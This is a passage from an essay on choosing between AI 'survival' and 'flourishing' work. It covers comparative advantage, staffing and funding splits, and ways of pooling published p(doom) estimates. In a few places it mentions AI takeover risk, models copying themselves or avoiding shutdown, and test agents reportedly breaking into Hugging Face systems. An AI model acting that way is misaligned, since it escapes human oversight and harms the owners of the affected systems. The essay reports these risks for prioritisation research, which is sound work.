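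The chance of catastrophe still matters because it affects how much each unit is worth. If a unit of either kind removes the same small fraction of its problem, the units' relative value equals the relative scale of the two problems. With F at 50%, the number of flourishing units that one survival unit is worth equals the odds of catastrophe, which are 1.5 when the chance of catastrophe is 60%. With F at 10%, the chance would have to be 93% for a survival unit to be worth that much. So with F at 50%, someone who estimates a 60% chance should be indifferent to the swap, and someone who adopts the pooled estimate of 10% should favour it.

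That result holds only if each job has room for just one person. If either job had room for both people, both should do survival work if the chance of catastrophe is 60%, and both should do flourishing work if it is 10%. The swap would then be the best arrangement only if the chance were between 25% and 44%.

80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* makes the same point with two workers. Carlie would produce 2 units in research or 7 in outreach, and Dave would produce 1 or 4. If outreach has room for both, both should do it. If each job has room for only one person, Dave should do research, because he would give up 3 units by leaving outreach and Carlie would give up 5. But Dave's personal fit, meaning his productivity in a job compared with other people likely to take it, is better in outreach, where he is 57% as productive as Carlie, than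 in research, where he is 50% as productive. If he chose by personal fit alone, he would pick the wrong job.

### Whether people would swap

Comparative advantage also matters only if people respond to one another's choices. If Dave insists on doing outreach, Carlie should do research, where she can at least add 2 units. Similarly, if the optimist insists on taking the only flourishing job, the pessimist should do survival work. 80,000 Hours warns that people who radically disagree about what is best will probably ignore what the others do. This is a serious problem here, since the optimist and the pessimist chose different work because they radically disagree about the chance of catastrophe.

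A pessimist who put the risk of catastrophe at 90% would have little reason to agree to the swap. With F at 50%, they would value a unit of survival work at nine units of flourishing work, so they would see the swap as losing the equivalent of 36 units of flourishing work to gain 6. The optimist would have to offer something else in return. But if the optimist could produce 12 units of survival work instead of 6, the swap would yield 12 units of survival work and 8 of flourishing work. That is more of both than before, so people could agree to the swap whatever they thought of the risk.

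Smaller concessions are easier to make. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* gives the example of someone choosing between a project that they value at 10 and others in their community value at 30, and a project that they value at 11 and the others value at 10. It recommends the first project. The others may know something that this person doesn't, and even if they don't, a small sacrifice earns goodwill that the person can draw on later. A pessimist might therefore choose an alignment project that also makes it harder for people to seize power with AI, even if another project would reduce the risk of catastrophe slightly more.

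The example also assumes that people work equally well whatever they believe. Benson-Tilsen's warning about motivation suggests they may not. If units of both kinds are equally valuable, the swap raises total output from 12 to 14. That gain disappears if both people lose a seventh of their output by working on something they don't believe in. Belief can also affect which projects people choose. An optimist who thinks alignment is easy may not look for the failures that worry pessimists most. This effect matters less in a job such as protecting a laboratory's computers, where the employer has already identified the task.

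People also tend to become skilled at what they believe in, because they spend years studying it. Sorting people by belief or by comparative advantage will therefore often give the same result. The exceptions are mostly people who trained for something else first. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Gregory Lewis, who also wrote the defence of epistemic modesty. Lewis had studied medicine, and chose to work on biological risks partly because doctors are better placed than most people to work on them. Someone with that background might reasonably do the same even if they thought AI was the greater danger.

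### What one more person adds

A person choosing a job should consider how much more would get done with them than without them, which can be much less than the average value of the work. Suppose 1,000 alignment researchers together reduce the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, an average of 0.01 points each. If 500 of them alone would have reduced it by 8 points, the other 500 add an average of only 0.004 points each, and one more researcher would probably add even less.

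The value of taking a job depends partly on whether someone else would have taken it. Suppose an alignment job is worth 10 and there is an 80% chance that an equally good candidate would take it if the researcher didn't. The researcher then adds 2 through the job itself, but as 80,000 Hours points out, taking it also frees the other candidate to do something else. If that person would then do flourishing work worth 6, the researcher adds 2 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.8 in total. The total depends partly on p(doom), because a pessimist who considers flourishing work nearly worthless would put it closer to 2.

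The same reasoning applies to a whole field. Imagine that 100 people divide themselves between survival and flourishing work, and that the value of the future is proportional to

(survival staff)^0.03 × (flourishing staff)^0.02.

Doubling the survival staff raises the value of the future by 2.1%, and doubling the flourishing staff raises it by 1.4%. The best split is 60 to 40, in proportion to the exponents. A split of 90 to 10 loses about 1.5% of the value, and 99 to 1 loses about 5.7%. (The formula breaks down if nobody does one kind of work, because it then makes the future worthless.)

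When people are split 60 to 40 between survival work and flourishing work, one more person adds the same amount in either. At 90 to 10, one more person adds six times as much in flourishing work as in survival work, even though survival work has the larger exponent. At 99 to 1, they add 66 times as much.

People who ignore what others are doing can choose badly whichever estimate they use. If 100 people all adopt the same pooled estimate, conclude that survival work matters more and act on it, nobody will do flourishing work. If they act on their own estimates instead and 90 of them are pessimists, 90 will do survival work and 10 will do flourishing work. They lose less this way, but only because they disagree, and the number of pessimists in a field may have nothing to do with how many survival workers it needs.

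Looking at the current split helps, but people can overreact to it. If 60 of the 90 survival workers notice that flourishing work is short of people and all move at once, the split becomes 30 to 70, which loses about 1%. They need to consider where others work now and where they are about to go.

The pessimist and the optimist from the earlier example can use this formula without arranging a swap if it counts units of work instead of people. The pessimist should choose flourishing work if one unit of it adds more than 1.25 times as much as a unit of survival work, and the optimist should if it adds more than three times as much. With these exponents, the pessimist reaches that threshold when survival work makes up more than 65% of the total, and the optimist when it makes up more than 82%. Between 65% and 82%, the pessimist should do flourishing work and the optimist should do survival work,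 the opposite of what their beliefs alone would have led them to choose.

The exponents themselves depend on the chance of catastrophe. An exponent of 0.03 is about right if that chance is 30% and doubling the survival staff would remove a twentieth of the risk, because S would rise from 70% to 71.5%, a gain of 2.1%. If the chance is 60%, the same doubling raises S from 40% to 43%, a gain of 7.5%. Keeping the flourishing exponent at 0.02 gives these results:

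| Chance of catastrophe | Survival exponent | Best split, survival to flourishing | Value lost by a 60–40 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.008 | 29 to 71 | 0.6% |
| 30% | 0.03 | 60 to 40 | 0% |
| 60% | 0.104 | 84 to 16 | 1.7% |

A field that planned for a 10% chance of catastrophe when the real figure was 60% would lose about 8% of the value, and one that made the opposite mistake would lose about 2%. Splitting people 60 to 40 between the two kinds of work would lose less than 2% in either case. P(doom) therefore still matters when people choose by comparative advantage, but a field that keeps a reasonable number of people in both kinds of work loses less if its estimate is wrong.

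### Where the people are now

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counted about 1,100 full-time-equivalent staff in AI safety, with about 600 in technical work and 500 in other work such as policy and advocacy. The count included eight people at Forethought. The total is probably too low. One reader noticed that the figures for earlier years had risen since a previous version, and suggested that the new count might be missing a third to a half of the field.

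Far fewer people work on flourishing. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* reports that only a few dozen people are working to stop a small group from using AI to gain extreme power, and even fewer do so full time. Comparing three dozen people with 1,100 gives a split of 97 to 3. This split is rough because the three dozen exclude people working on digital minds, AI character and space, and some of the 1,100 work on present-day harms or on flourishing. Forethought's guess that flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected implies a split between 91 to 9 and 99 to 1.

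With the exponents in the table, even a person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 60% should want more than 9% of people in flourishing work. A split of 91 to 9 would be right only if the chance were about 75%, and 99 to 1 only if it were about 98%. But the result depends heavily on how much flourishing work achieves. If its exponent were 0.002 instead of 0.02, the best split would be 80 to 20 at a 10% chance of catastrophe and 98 to 2 at 60%. Whether a field at 91 to 9 needs more flourishing workers or fewer would then depend on whether the researcher uses their own estimate or the pooled one.

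### Where the money comes from

Funding for survival work has grown faster than the number of people doing it. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) states that the organization's commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and were on course to exceed $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Its biosecurity grants grew from $65 million in 2025 to more than $150 million by September 2026.

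By contrast, the only public grant programme on AI-enabled power concentration that 80,000 Hours knew of in September 2025 was worth $4 million, though more money was available privately. A precise comparison of funding for survival and flourishing is difficult because funders usually classify grants by subject. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) found that 86% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money went to AI and 7% to biological risks, but an AI grant could support either survival or flourishing.

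The fund's 2026 main round may have moved towards flourishing. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide from a platform for funding charitable projects, the round recommended $63.13 million, of which the freedom track accounted for $31.22 million. The fund had expected that track to direct $2–4 million. But the track's name doesn't reliably indicate what kind of work it supports, because in 2025 the freedom recommenders provided most of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's grant.

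Coefficient Giving still provides most AI safety funding. Manifund's figures for 13 AI safety funders add up to about $566 million in 2025, of which Coefficient Giving provided $409 million, or 72%. (Coefficient Giving's own figure is lower, at $351 million, because Manifund's includes a broader fund for catastrophic risks.) For 2026, Manifund expected Coefficient Giving to provide $1 billion of about $1.85 billion, or 54%. These totals count some money twice because funders also give to one another. Much of the apparent fall in Coefficient Giving's share comes from $250 million that Manifund expected from the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of its AI resilience grants by 1 November. Without that money, the share would be 62%.

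The money comes from even fewer people than these shares suggest. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna provide most of Coefficient Giving's funds, and Moskovitz also provided $29.03 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round. Coefficient Giving directed over $200 million from other donors in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, but that total covers all its causes, including global health and animal welfare.

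Forethought thinks donations to flourishing work are especially valuable because Coefficient Giving funds work on AI takeover and pandemics but would not want to fund many areas of flourishing work. A small donor who thinks survival work is more important overall might therefore still do more good by funding flourishing work, if Coefficient Giving would have paid for the survival project anyway.

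But Coefficient Giving does not fund every good survival project. In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, Lewars (2026), who advises large donors, quotes the funder as saying it can typically direct outside donors to opportunities 2–5 times as cost-effective as its own marginal spending on AI safety. So donors should ask about particular projects before assuming that survival work has enough money.

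Lewars would prefer two separate funders of Coefficient Giving's size to one twice as large. A single programme officer's decision can determine whether an organisation survives, and Lewars has been in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient Giving would think. An organisation this dependent on one funder may choose its work according to the funder's estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe instead of its own. Lewars concedes that new funders might poach scarce staff, hire people with the same opinions, or pay for the same project twice.

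Donors who try to fill gaps can also end up waiting for one another. Each hopes someone else will fund a promising charity so that their own money can go elsewhere, and meanwhile the charity's leaders spend their time raising money. 80,000 Hours suggests that donors agree on a minimum standard and fund up to half of what any project that clearly exceeds it needs. This also lets donors specialise. If they agree on the standard, a donor who knows about alignment and one who knows about digital minds can each judge projects in their own area without agreeing on p(doom).

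For many people, working on AI safety is now more useful than earning money to fund it. Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments were on course to almost triple in 2026, while the field's technical workforce had been growing by about 21% a year. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. A pessimist who would be mediocre at alignment research could still help by managing or recruiting people who are better at it.

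### How well people can judge their fit

To find their comparative advantage, people need to know how well others would do the same jobs and what they would do instead. 80,000 Hours thinks this is so hard to know that it advises people to start with the job where they would do the most good if nobody else responded, and to adjust only as far as they have evidence about other people.

The comparison is easiest when two people know each other and are considering the same two jobs. In 80,000 Hours' early days, Benjamin Todd and his colleague Matt were each choosing between running the organisation and earning money to fund it and other projects. They judged that Todd would run it better and that Matt could earn more, so Todd became its head and Matt earned to give.

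Applicants who don't know their rivals can ask employers how good the next-best candidate is and what that person would do if they didn't get the job. They can also ask how large a donation the employer would accept in place of hiring them. But work on flourishing has few employers to ask and few jobs. 80,000 Hours does not yet know of a way to prevent power concentration that it would confidently recommend to many people. It advises most people to keep the danger in mind instead of working on it directly, partly because careless work could give ideas to people who want to seize power. One more person working on flourishing may therefore add much less than the field's small size suggests.

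Forethought also says that newcomers often find it hard to contribute to flourishing work. It thinks the work suits people with broad research knowledge who are comfortable in an undeveloped field and take unusual ethical ideas seriously. It advises many others to build up skills or savings until there are more opportunities, and expects many people to be so poorly suited to the work that they should reduce existential risk instead. Building up skills takes time, though, and Coefficient Giving thinks transformative AI may arrive within the next few years. People should give more weight to the skills they already have if time is short.

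Some skills are useful for both survival and flourishing work. Researchers who audit AI models for hidden loyalties make it harder for people to seize power, and the same methods can reveal models that might try to take control themselves. If everyone's skills transferred equally well, nobody would have a comparative advantage, and the choice would again depend on which work was more valuable. Some people could also do both at once. Suppose the pessimist could produce either 10 units of survival work or 8 of flourishing work, but could produce 7 of survival work and 5 of flourishing work by doing audits. With F at 50%, the audits would be the best choice if the chance of catastrophe were between 30% and 63%.

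Outside such a range, the difference in importance may be too large for fit to overcome. With F at 50% and a 95% chance of catastrophe, a unit of survival work is worth 19 units of flourishing work. At a 5% chance, the ratio is reversed. The optimist in the example is only three times as productive in survival work as in flourishing work, so they should do flourishing work if they put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and the field has room.

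Even for pessimists, personal fit can decide which work to choose. Forethought's log-odds model assumes that very unlikely outcomes are hard to influence. Under this model, survival work is only 1.9 times as valuable as flourishing work at a 95% chance of catastrophe, so someone with that estimate who is twice as good at flourishing work should still choose it.

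## Which estimates exist and whose deserve weight

The examples so far used an imaginary group whose estimates averaged 10%. Real groups' estimates range from under 1% to about 50%, depending on who answers and how the question is worded, so a researcher who decides to defer still has to choose a group.

### Surveys and forecasts

The most familiar figure for AI researchers comes from an autumn 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. One question asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). That question set no time limit, but a version with a 100-year limit gave almost the same result.

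The organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience almost the same question before it began, and the mean answer was 50.5%. Small changes in the wording and two more years of AI progress may explain part of the gap. People who choose to attend such events are also probably more worried than most.

Estimates from people who work on existential risk for a living fall in between. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* gives the answers of the 59 who agreed to publish them. The median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The question covered every cause, so the answers are closer to 1−S than a p(doom) for AI alone would be. But several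 respondents pointed out that permanent disempowerment need not make the future bad, and one put extinction below 10%.

These leaders are a selected group too. One critic guessed that the invitation list covered only about 30% of the thinking on AI safety. Another listed camps the organisers should have drawn on, including campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine-learning researchers. An attendee thought about half of those camps were decently represented.

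Forecasters have usually given lower figures. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who have excellent records on short-term predictions, and published the results in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of individual estimates ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

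The institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), it asked about a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow until 2030 and at 10% if it is rapid. These are not probabilities of existential catastrophe, because the definition excludes an AI takeover that killed few people and includes a disaster that killed a fifth of humanity even if civilisation recovered.

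The public on this panel was less worried than the experts and superforecasters, at least about smaller disasters. Asked for the probability of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, the public gave 35%, the median expert 62% and the median superforecaster 70%.

| Group | Event | Deadline | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 0.38% | – |
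| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 3% | – |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment from AI | None | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 2% | – |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | AI kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 10% | – |
| Existential-risk leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% | 34% |
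| Harvard audience | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment from AI | None | 40–60% | 50.5% |

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. The models learned from human writing, which includes many such estimates, so their estimate adds little to the human ones.

If the Harvard audience is left out, no weighting of these groups can produce an average above 34%. With F at 50%, and if neglectedness and tractability cancel, the break-even chance of catastrophe is 50%, so a person who defers to any mixture of the other groups should choose flourishing work. The leaders' own priorities are consistent with this. Of the 59, 43 wanted the field to put more resources into preventing people from using AI to seize power, and on average they also wanted more work on better futures.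 They leaned slightly against putting more into misaligned AI, although those who expected human-level AI by 2032 leaned the other way. (A critic thought some respondents had imagined a fixed budget and others a growing one, so the small lean may mean little.)

### What individuals mean by their numbers

Well-known researchers often give higher figures than the surveys do, but they are estimating different things. On 9 November 2026, Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and nobody, including the US president, could stop them. He puts the chance at about even if people build AI as quickly and easily as they can (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, which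 reproduces the lectures). He hopes the real figure is much lower, because he doesn't expect them to go that fast.

Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September Christiano had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. The 50% figure from two months later assumes the fastest path and the 15% doesn't, so a reader who saw only the headlines might wrongly think his estimate had jumped. A 15% chance of losing control of civilisation could also reasonably count as high. He did become more worried about one step, raising from a half to about two thirds his estimate of the chance that AI progress keeps accelerating.

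Estimates can also change as people repeat them. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade was over 10%. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes this correctly, but its summary refers to extinction "this decade", which had about four years left. The notes to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) list two other estimates beside Hubinger's. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

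A comment on the summit survey shows how to convert an estimate of AI takeover into an estimate of extinction. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, put the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks a takeover would have about a 25% chance of leading to human extinction. Multiplying the two gives about a 9% chance of extinction through AI takeover. With F at 10%, the shortfall in flourishing is 17 times as large as the risk if the chance of existential catastrophe is 35%, and over 90 times as large if it is 9%. The right figure for S depends on how much value a future under AI control would have, which neither probability measures.

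Collections of famous people's estimates usually omit such details. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists 11 estimates, from under 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It gives Christiano's estimate as 46%, the highest of his three answers from April 2023. It gives Hinton's as 10–20%, which is his all-things-considered estimate, not his own. Averaging the list therefore combines estimates of different events, and Hinton's already takes account of other people's opinions.

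### Turning many estimates into one

Suppose five people estimate the chance of catastrophe at 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% and 90%. The median is 10% and the arithmetic mean is 31%. A third method, the geometric mean of odds, converts each probability p into odds, p/(1−p), then multiplies the odds together and takes the fifth root:

(1/99 × 1/19 × 1/9 × 1 × 9)^(1/5) ≈ 0.22.

Odds of 0.22 correspond to a probability of 18%. With F at 10%, the shortfall in flourishing is 81 times as large as the risk of catastrophe using the median, 41 times using the geometric mean and 20 times using the arithmetic mean.

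All three favour flourishing work, but they can disagree in closer cases. If F is 50% and flourishing work is three times less promising once neglectedness and tractability are counted, the ratios fall to 3, 1.5 and 0.7. Only someone using the arithmetic mean should then do survival work. The method also affects how people should be divided between the two kinds of work. In the earlier staffing example, the best split was 29 survival workers to 71 flourishing workers at a 10% chance of catastrophe, and 60 to 40 at a 30% chance.

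Each method has a different weakness. The median would stay at 10% if the two most pessimistic people raised their estimates to 90% and 99%, though most people would think the group had become more worried. The arithmetic mean gives a lot of influence to high answers, including those of people who write 50% because they have no idea. The geometric mean is very sensitive to answers close to zero or one. If the most optimistic person said 0.01% instead of 1%, the geometric mean would drop from 18% to 8%. If that person said zero, as seven people in the 2022 tournament did, the geometric mean would be zero whatever everyone else thought.

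For the list of 11 famous people, taking the midpoint of each range gives a median of 20%, an arithmetic mean of 41% and a geometric mean of 36%. Without LeCun, the geometric mean rises to 57%. With F at 50%, leaving him out would change the recommended work from flourishing to survival.

The arithmetic mean has the strongest theoretical support as a guide to choosing work. If each respondent is equally likely to have the right probability, the chance of catastrophe is the mean of their answers. With F fixed, the gains from each kind of work rise or fall in proportion to that chance. The median is safer when a survey contains many careless answers. Someone who knows little about the respondents could work out the choice with each average and look further only if the two choices differ.

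### What the 2022 forecasters got right and wrong

The superforecasters' low estimates would deserve extra weight if people who forecast well also tended to think the risk was low. The 2022 tournament offers a partial test of this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have resolved so far.

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. These are the probabilities that each group gave to what actually happened:

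| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On average, the experts gave the actual results 2.5 times as much probability as the other group did. The four results together probably favour the experts by a factor much closer to 2.5 than to the 65 they would give if they were independent, because all four reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than expected. With a factor of 2.5, someone who had trusted the two groups equally on the pace of AI should now think there is about a 70% chance that the experts had the better picture of it.

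The experts' advantage did not extend to other subjects. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. The median expert forecast that carbon capture plants would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster forecast 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts may expect faster change in whatever they study, which would explain why they did better than the superforecasters on AI but worse on carbon capture.

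Across all resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters were no more accurate than simple rules that assumed no change or a continuation of current trends. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, which supports Lewis's argument for averaging, at least on questions of this kind.

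The institute also checked whether forecasters' accuracy was related to their estimates of long-run risk, and found correlations close to zero. The tournament therefore gives no reason to favour low estimates of AI risk on the grounds that good forecasters hold them, or high ones on the grounds that the experts were less wrong about AI. But with only 38 questions and small differences in accuracy, the test could have missed a modest relationship.

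Superforecasters have also changed their minds since 2022. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters rated the likely impact of AI by 2040 on a ten-point scale, nine months after they first did so. The superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 points, about twice as much as the experts'. They now expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the experts do. Both groups may still be underestimating AI progress. Their median forecasts for the longest task AI would complete with that reliability by the end of 2026 were about three and a half hours, and a model reached three hours and six minutes on 8 May, while the survey was still open.

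A person who defers to superforecasters should therefore not treat their 0.38% from 2022 as a current estimate. Elga's rule was to believe what advisers would believe if they knew what one knows. The 2026 panel gives a rough guide to how far learning about recent AI progress might move the superforecasters, since its median expert's chance of a deadly AI catastrophe is five times higher with rapid progress than with slow progress. Multiplying 0.38% by five gives only about 2%, so surprise at the pace of AI can close some, but not most, of the gap between superforecasters and safety leaders.

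### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether sceptics and pessimists about AI risk would converge if they heard each other out. It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were experts suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in effective altruism. Over eight weeks, participants read background material, debated online and by video, and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

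In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, sceptical and worried participants barely changed their estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the arguments had not caused the changes in their estimates. The study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so a takeover that left a large population and a growing economy would not have counted.

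Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding was not the main cause of their disagreement. They also largely agreed about whether powerful AI was coming. The median forecast in each group was about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant areas. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics expected this by 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what happened to other large mammals after humans arrived, and put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps.

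One reader suggested that temperament may not be why the worried group favours such arguments, since anyone predicting an unprecedented event needs a more elaborate argument than someone who can point to history. Another reader replied that this was probably the explanation, but that the result should still trouble the worried group. Long arguments about the future tend to be wrong, this reader said, and one that fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records is probably no exception. People who work on AI safety also have more to lose by changing their minds, because their sense of purpose depends on the danger being real.

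The groups agreed more about the distant future. Over the next thousand years, the median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being, and the median worried participant gave 40%. These forecasts help little in choosing work, because S covers only this century and low well-being would count against F. They suggest that many sceptics regard AI as dangerous but slow to arrive.

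Because the two groups did not converge, the pooled estimate depends heavily on the method. The arithmetic mean of the sceptics' median of 0.12% and the worried group's median of 20% is about 10%, while the geometric mean of odds gives under 2%. Yet both medians are well below 50%, so with F at 50% they would lead to the same kind of work. In percentage points, the researcher whose estimate is 60% is further from the worried group's median than the two groups' medians are from each other.

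### Whether Yudkowsky deserves extra weight

People who defer to one person rather than a group most often choose Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose estimate is above 95%. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that people should read Yudkowsky's arguments but give his estimate no more weight than that of any other intelligent person who has thought about AI risk for a long time.

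Garfinkel's evidence was a list of Yudkowsky's past predictions. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and thought it would lead to human extinction by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he described a small team with little computing power finding a few key insights, and their AI then rewriting its own code and rapidly transforming the world. Garfinkel argued that progress since then, which has needed huge amounts of computing power and data, fits Hanson's side better. He also thought Yudkowsky's estimate of around 50% in the early 2010s was far higher than the arguments of the time could justify, because those arguments relied on such a sudden leap.

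Garfinkel admitted that he had picked unfavourable examples, and that a full review would make Yudkowsky's record look better. Yudkowsky also made the nanotechnology prediction when he was about 20. Garfinkel counted it anyway because, like Yudkowsky's present prediction, it was a confident forecast, far from most people's, that a new technology would soon kill everyone. The 2008 prediction is harder to score now than it was in 2022. Yudkowsky was wrong about how much computing power AI would need, but Christiano's warning that AI may soon speed up its own development makes the prediction of rapid self-improvement look less extreme.

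Richard Ngo replied that people who do original work should be expected to have mixed records, and that researchers with cleaner records have often avoided mistakes by making no bold claims. Yudkowsky saw early on that AI could be extremely dangerous, and Ngo took the community's later move towards Yudkowsky's views as stronger evidence than anything on Garfinkel's list. Garfinkel answered that originality is different from accuracy. The first person to take the laboratory-leak theory of covid seriously, for example, isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true. He added that pioneers may be early because they formed their views before the evidence justified them, whereas sceptics who later came round have at least shown that they can change their minds.

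Ngo's better objection is about how people compare track records. Someone who publishes their own estimates will look overconfident next to someone who publishes all-things-considered estimates, even if the first person did the original thinking and the second mostly averaged other people's views. Giving the second person more weight for this would mean deferring to someone who had mostly deferred to others. A fair comparison would need both kinds of estimate from each person, and Yudkowsky seldom gave both with his past predictions.

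Ngo would therefore correct Yudkowsky's estimates for overconfidence and then give them substantial weight. Suppose nine other researchers average 10% and Yudkowsky says 95%. Garfinkel's rule counts each researcher equally, which gives an average of 18.5%. Giving Yudkowsky 30% of the weight raises the average to 35.5%, or to 21% if his estimate is first halved to correct for overconfidence. Without that correction, he would need 47% of the weight, nearly as much as the other nine combined, to bring the average to 50%. Garfinkel's critics and supporters could therefore often agree on which work to choose, even with F at 50%.

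Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that the exact probability still matters to funders. If AI is 99.99% certain to end civilisation, preventing an extinction-level pandemic is worth a ten-thousandth of what it would otherwise be. If the chance is below 50%, preventing the pandemic keeps more than half its value. The same holds for work on flourishing, which helps only if civilisation survives. Shah got the 99.99% figure second-hand. At 95%, the value would fall twentyfold instead, but someone who adopted either number without correcting it would still neglect nearly everything except AI.

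### What a record can show about a single catastrophe

A good record on ordinary questions shows that a person can tell a 20% chance from a 60% one. It is much weaker evidence that they can tell 0.38% from 3%, the superforecasters' and experts' respective estimates in 2022. A record of 1,000 independent forecasts could separate the two, because events with those probabilities would happen about 4 times and 30 times. Over 38 forecasts, the most likely counts would be zero and one, respectively. There is also only one human civilisation to observe, and nobody will score the forecasts if the catastrophe happens.

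A year without catastrophe is also weak evidence about whose estimate to trust. Suppose someone gives equal weight to Christiano's estimate of a 4% chance of losing control within a year and a sceptic's estimate of 0.1%. If the year passes without a loss of control, the odds shift to 0.999/0.96, or about 1.04 to 1, in the sceptic's favour, so the weight on the sceptic's estimate should rise from 50% to only about 51%.

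Earlier steps towards a catastrophe are more informative. One of the best cruxes in the 2023 collaboration was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics said they would become more worried if that happened, and the worried group said they would become less worried if it didn't. But the institute expected one of its top questions to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7. Someone who correctly predicts AI's abilities in 2030 may still be wrong about whether people will keep control of it.

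People may also disagree about what has happened. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Christiano thinks the episode followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a Breakthrough Journal article by two longtime critics of environmental predictions of doom, finds little evidence in it that the agents acted of their own volition. The article says the episode does show that such software can do serious harm, and it favours examining particular routes to disaster over arguing about a single probability. Christiano also says there is no model or comparable set of past events from which to calculate such a probability.

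The 2023 collaboration suggests that agreeing on the test in advance could limit such disputes. Before the next such incident, a sceptic at 1% and a pessimist at 60% could each write down what an AI system would have to do, or fail to do by a certain date, to move their estimate past the break-even point. Anyone deciding whom to trust could then give more weight to the one who sticks to what they wrote.

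## Whether the community's estimates are independent

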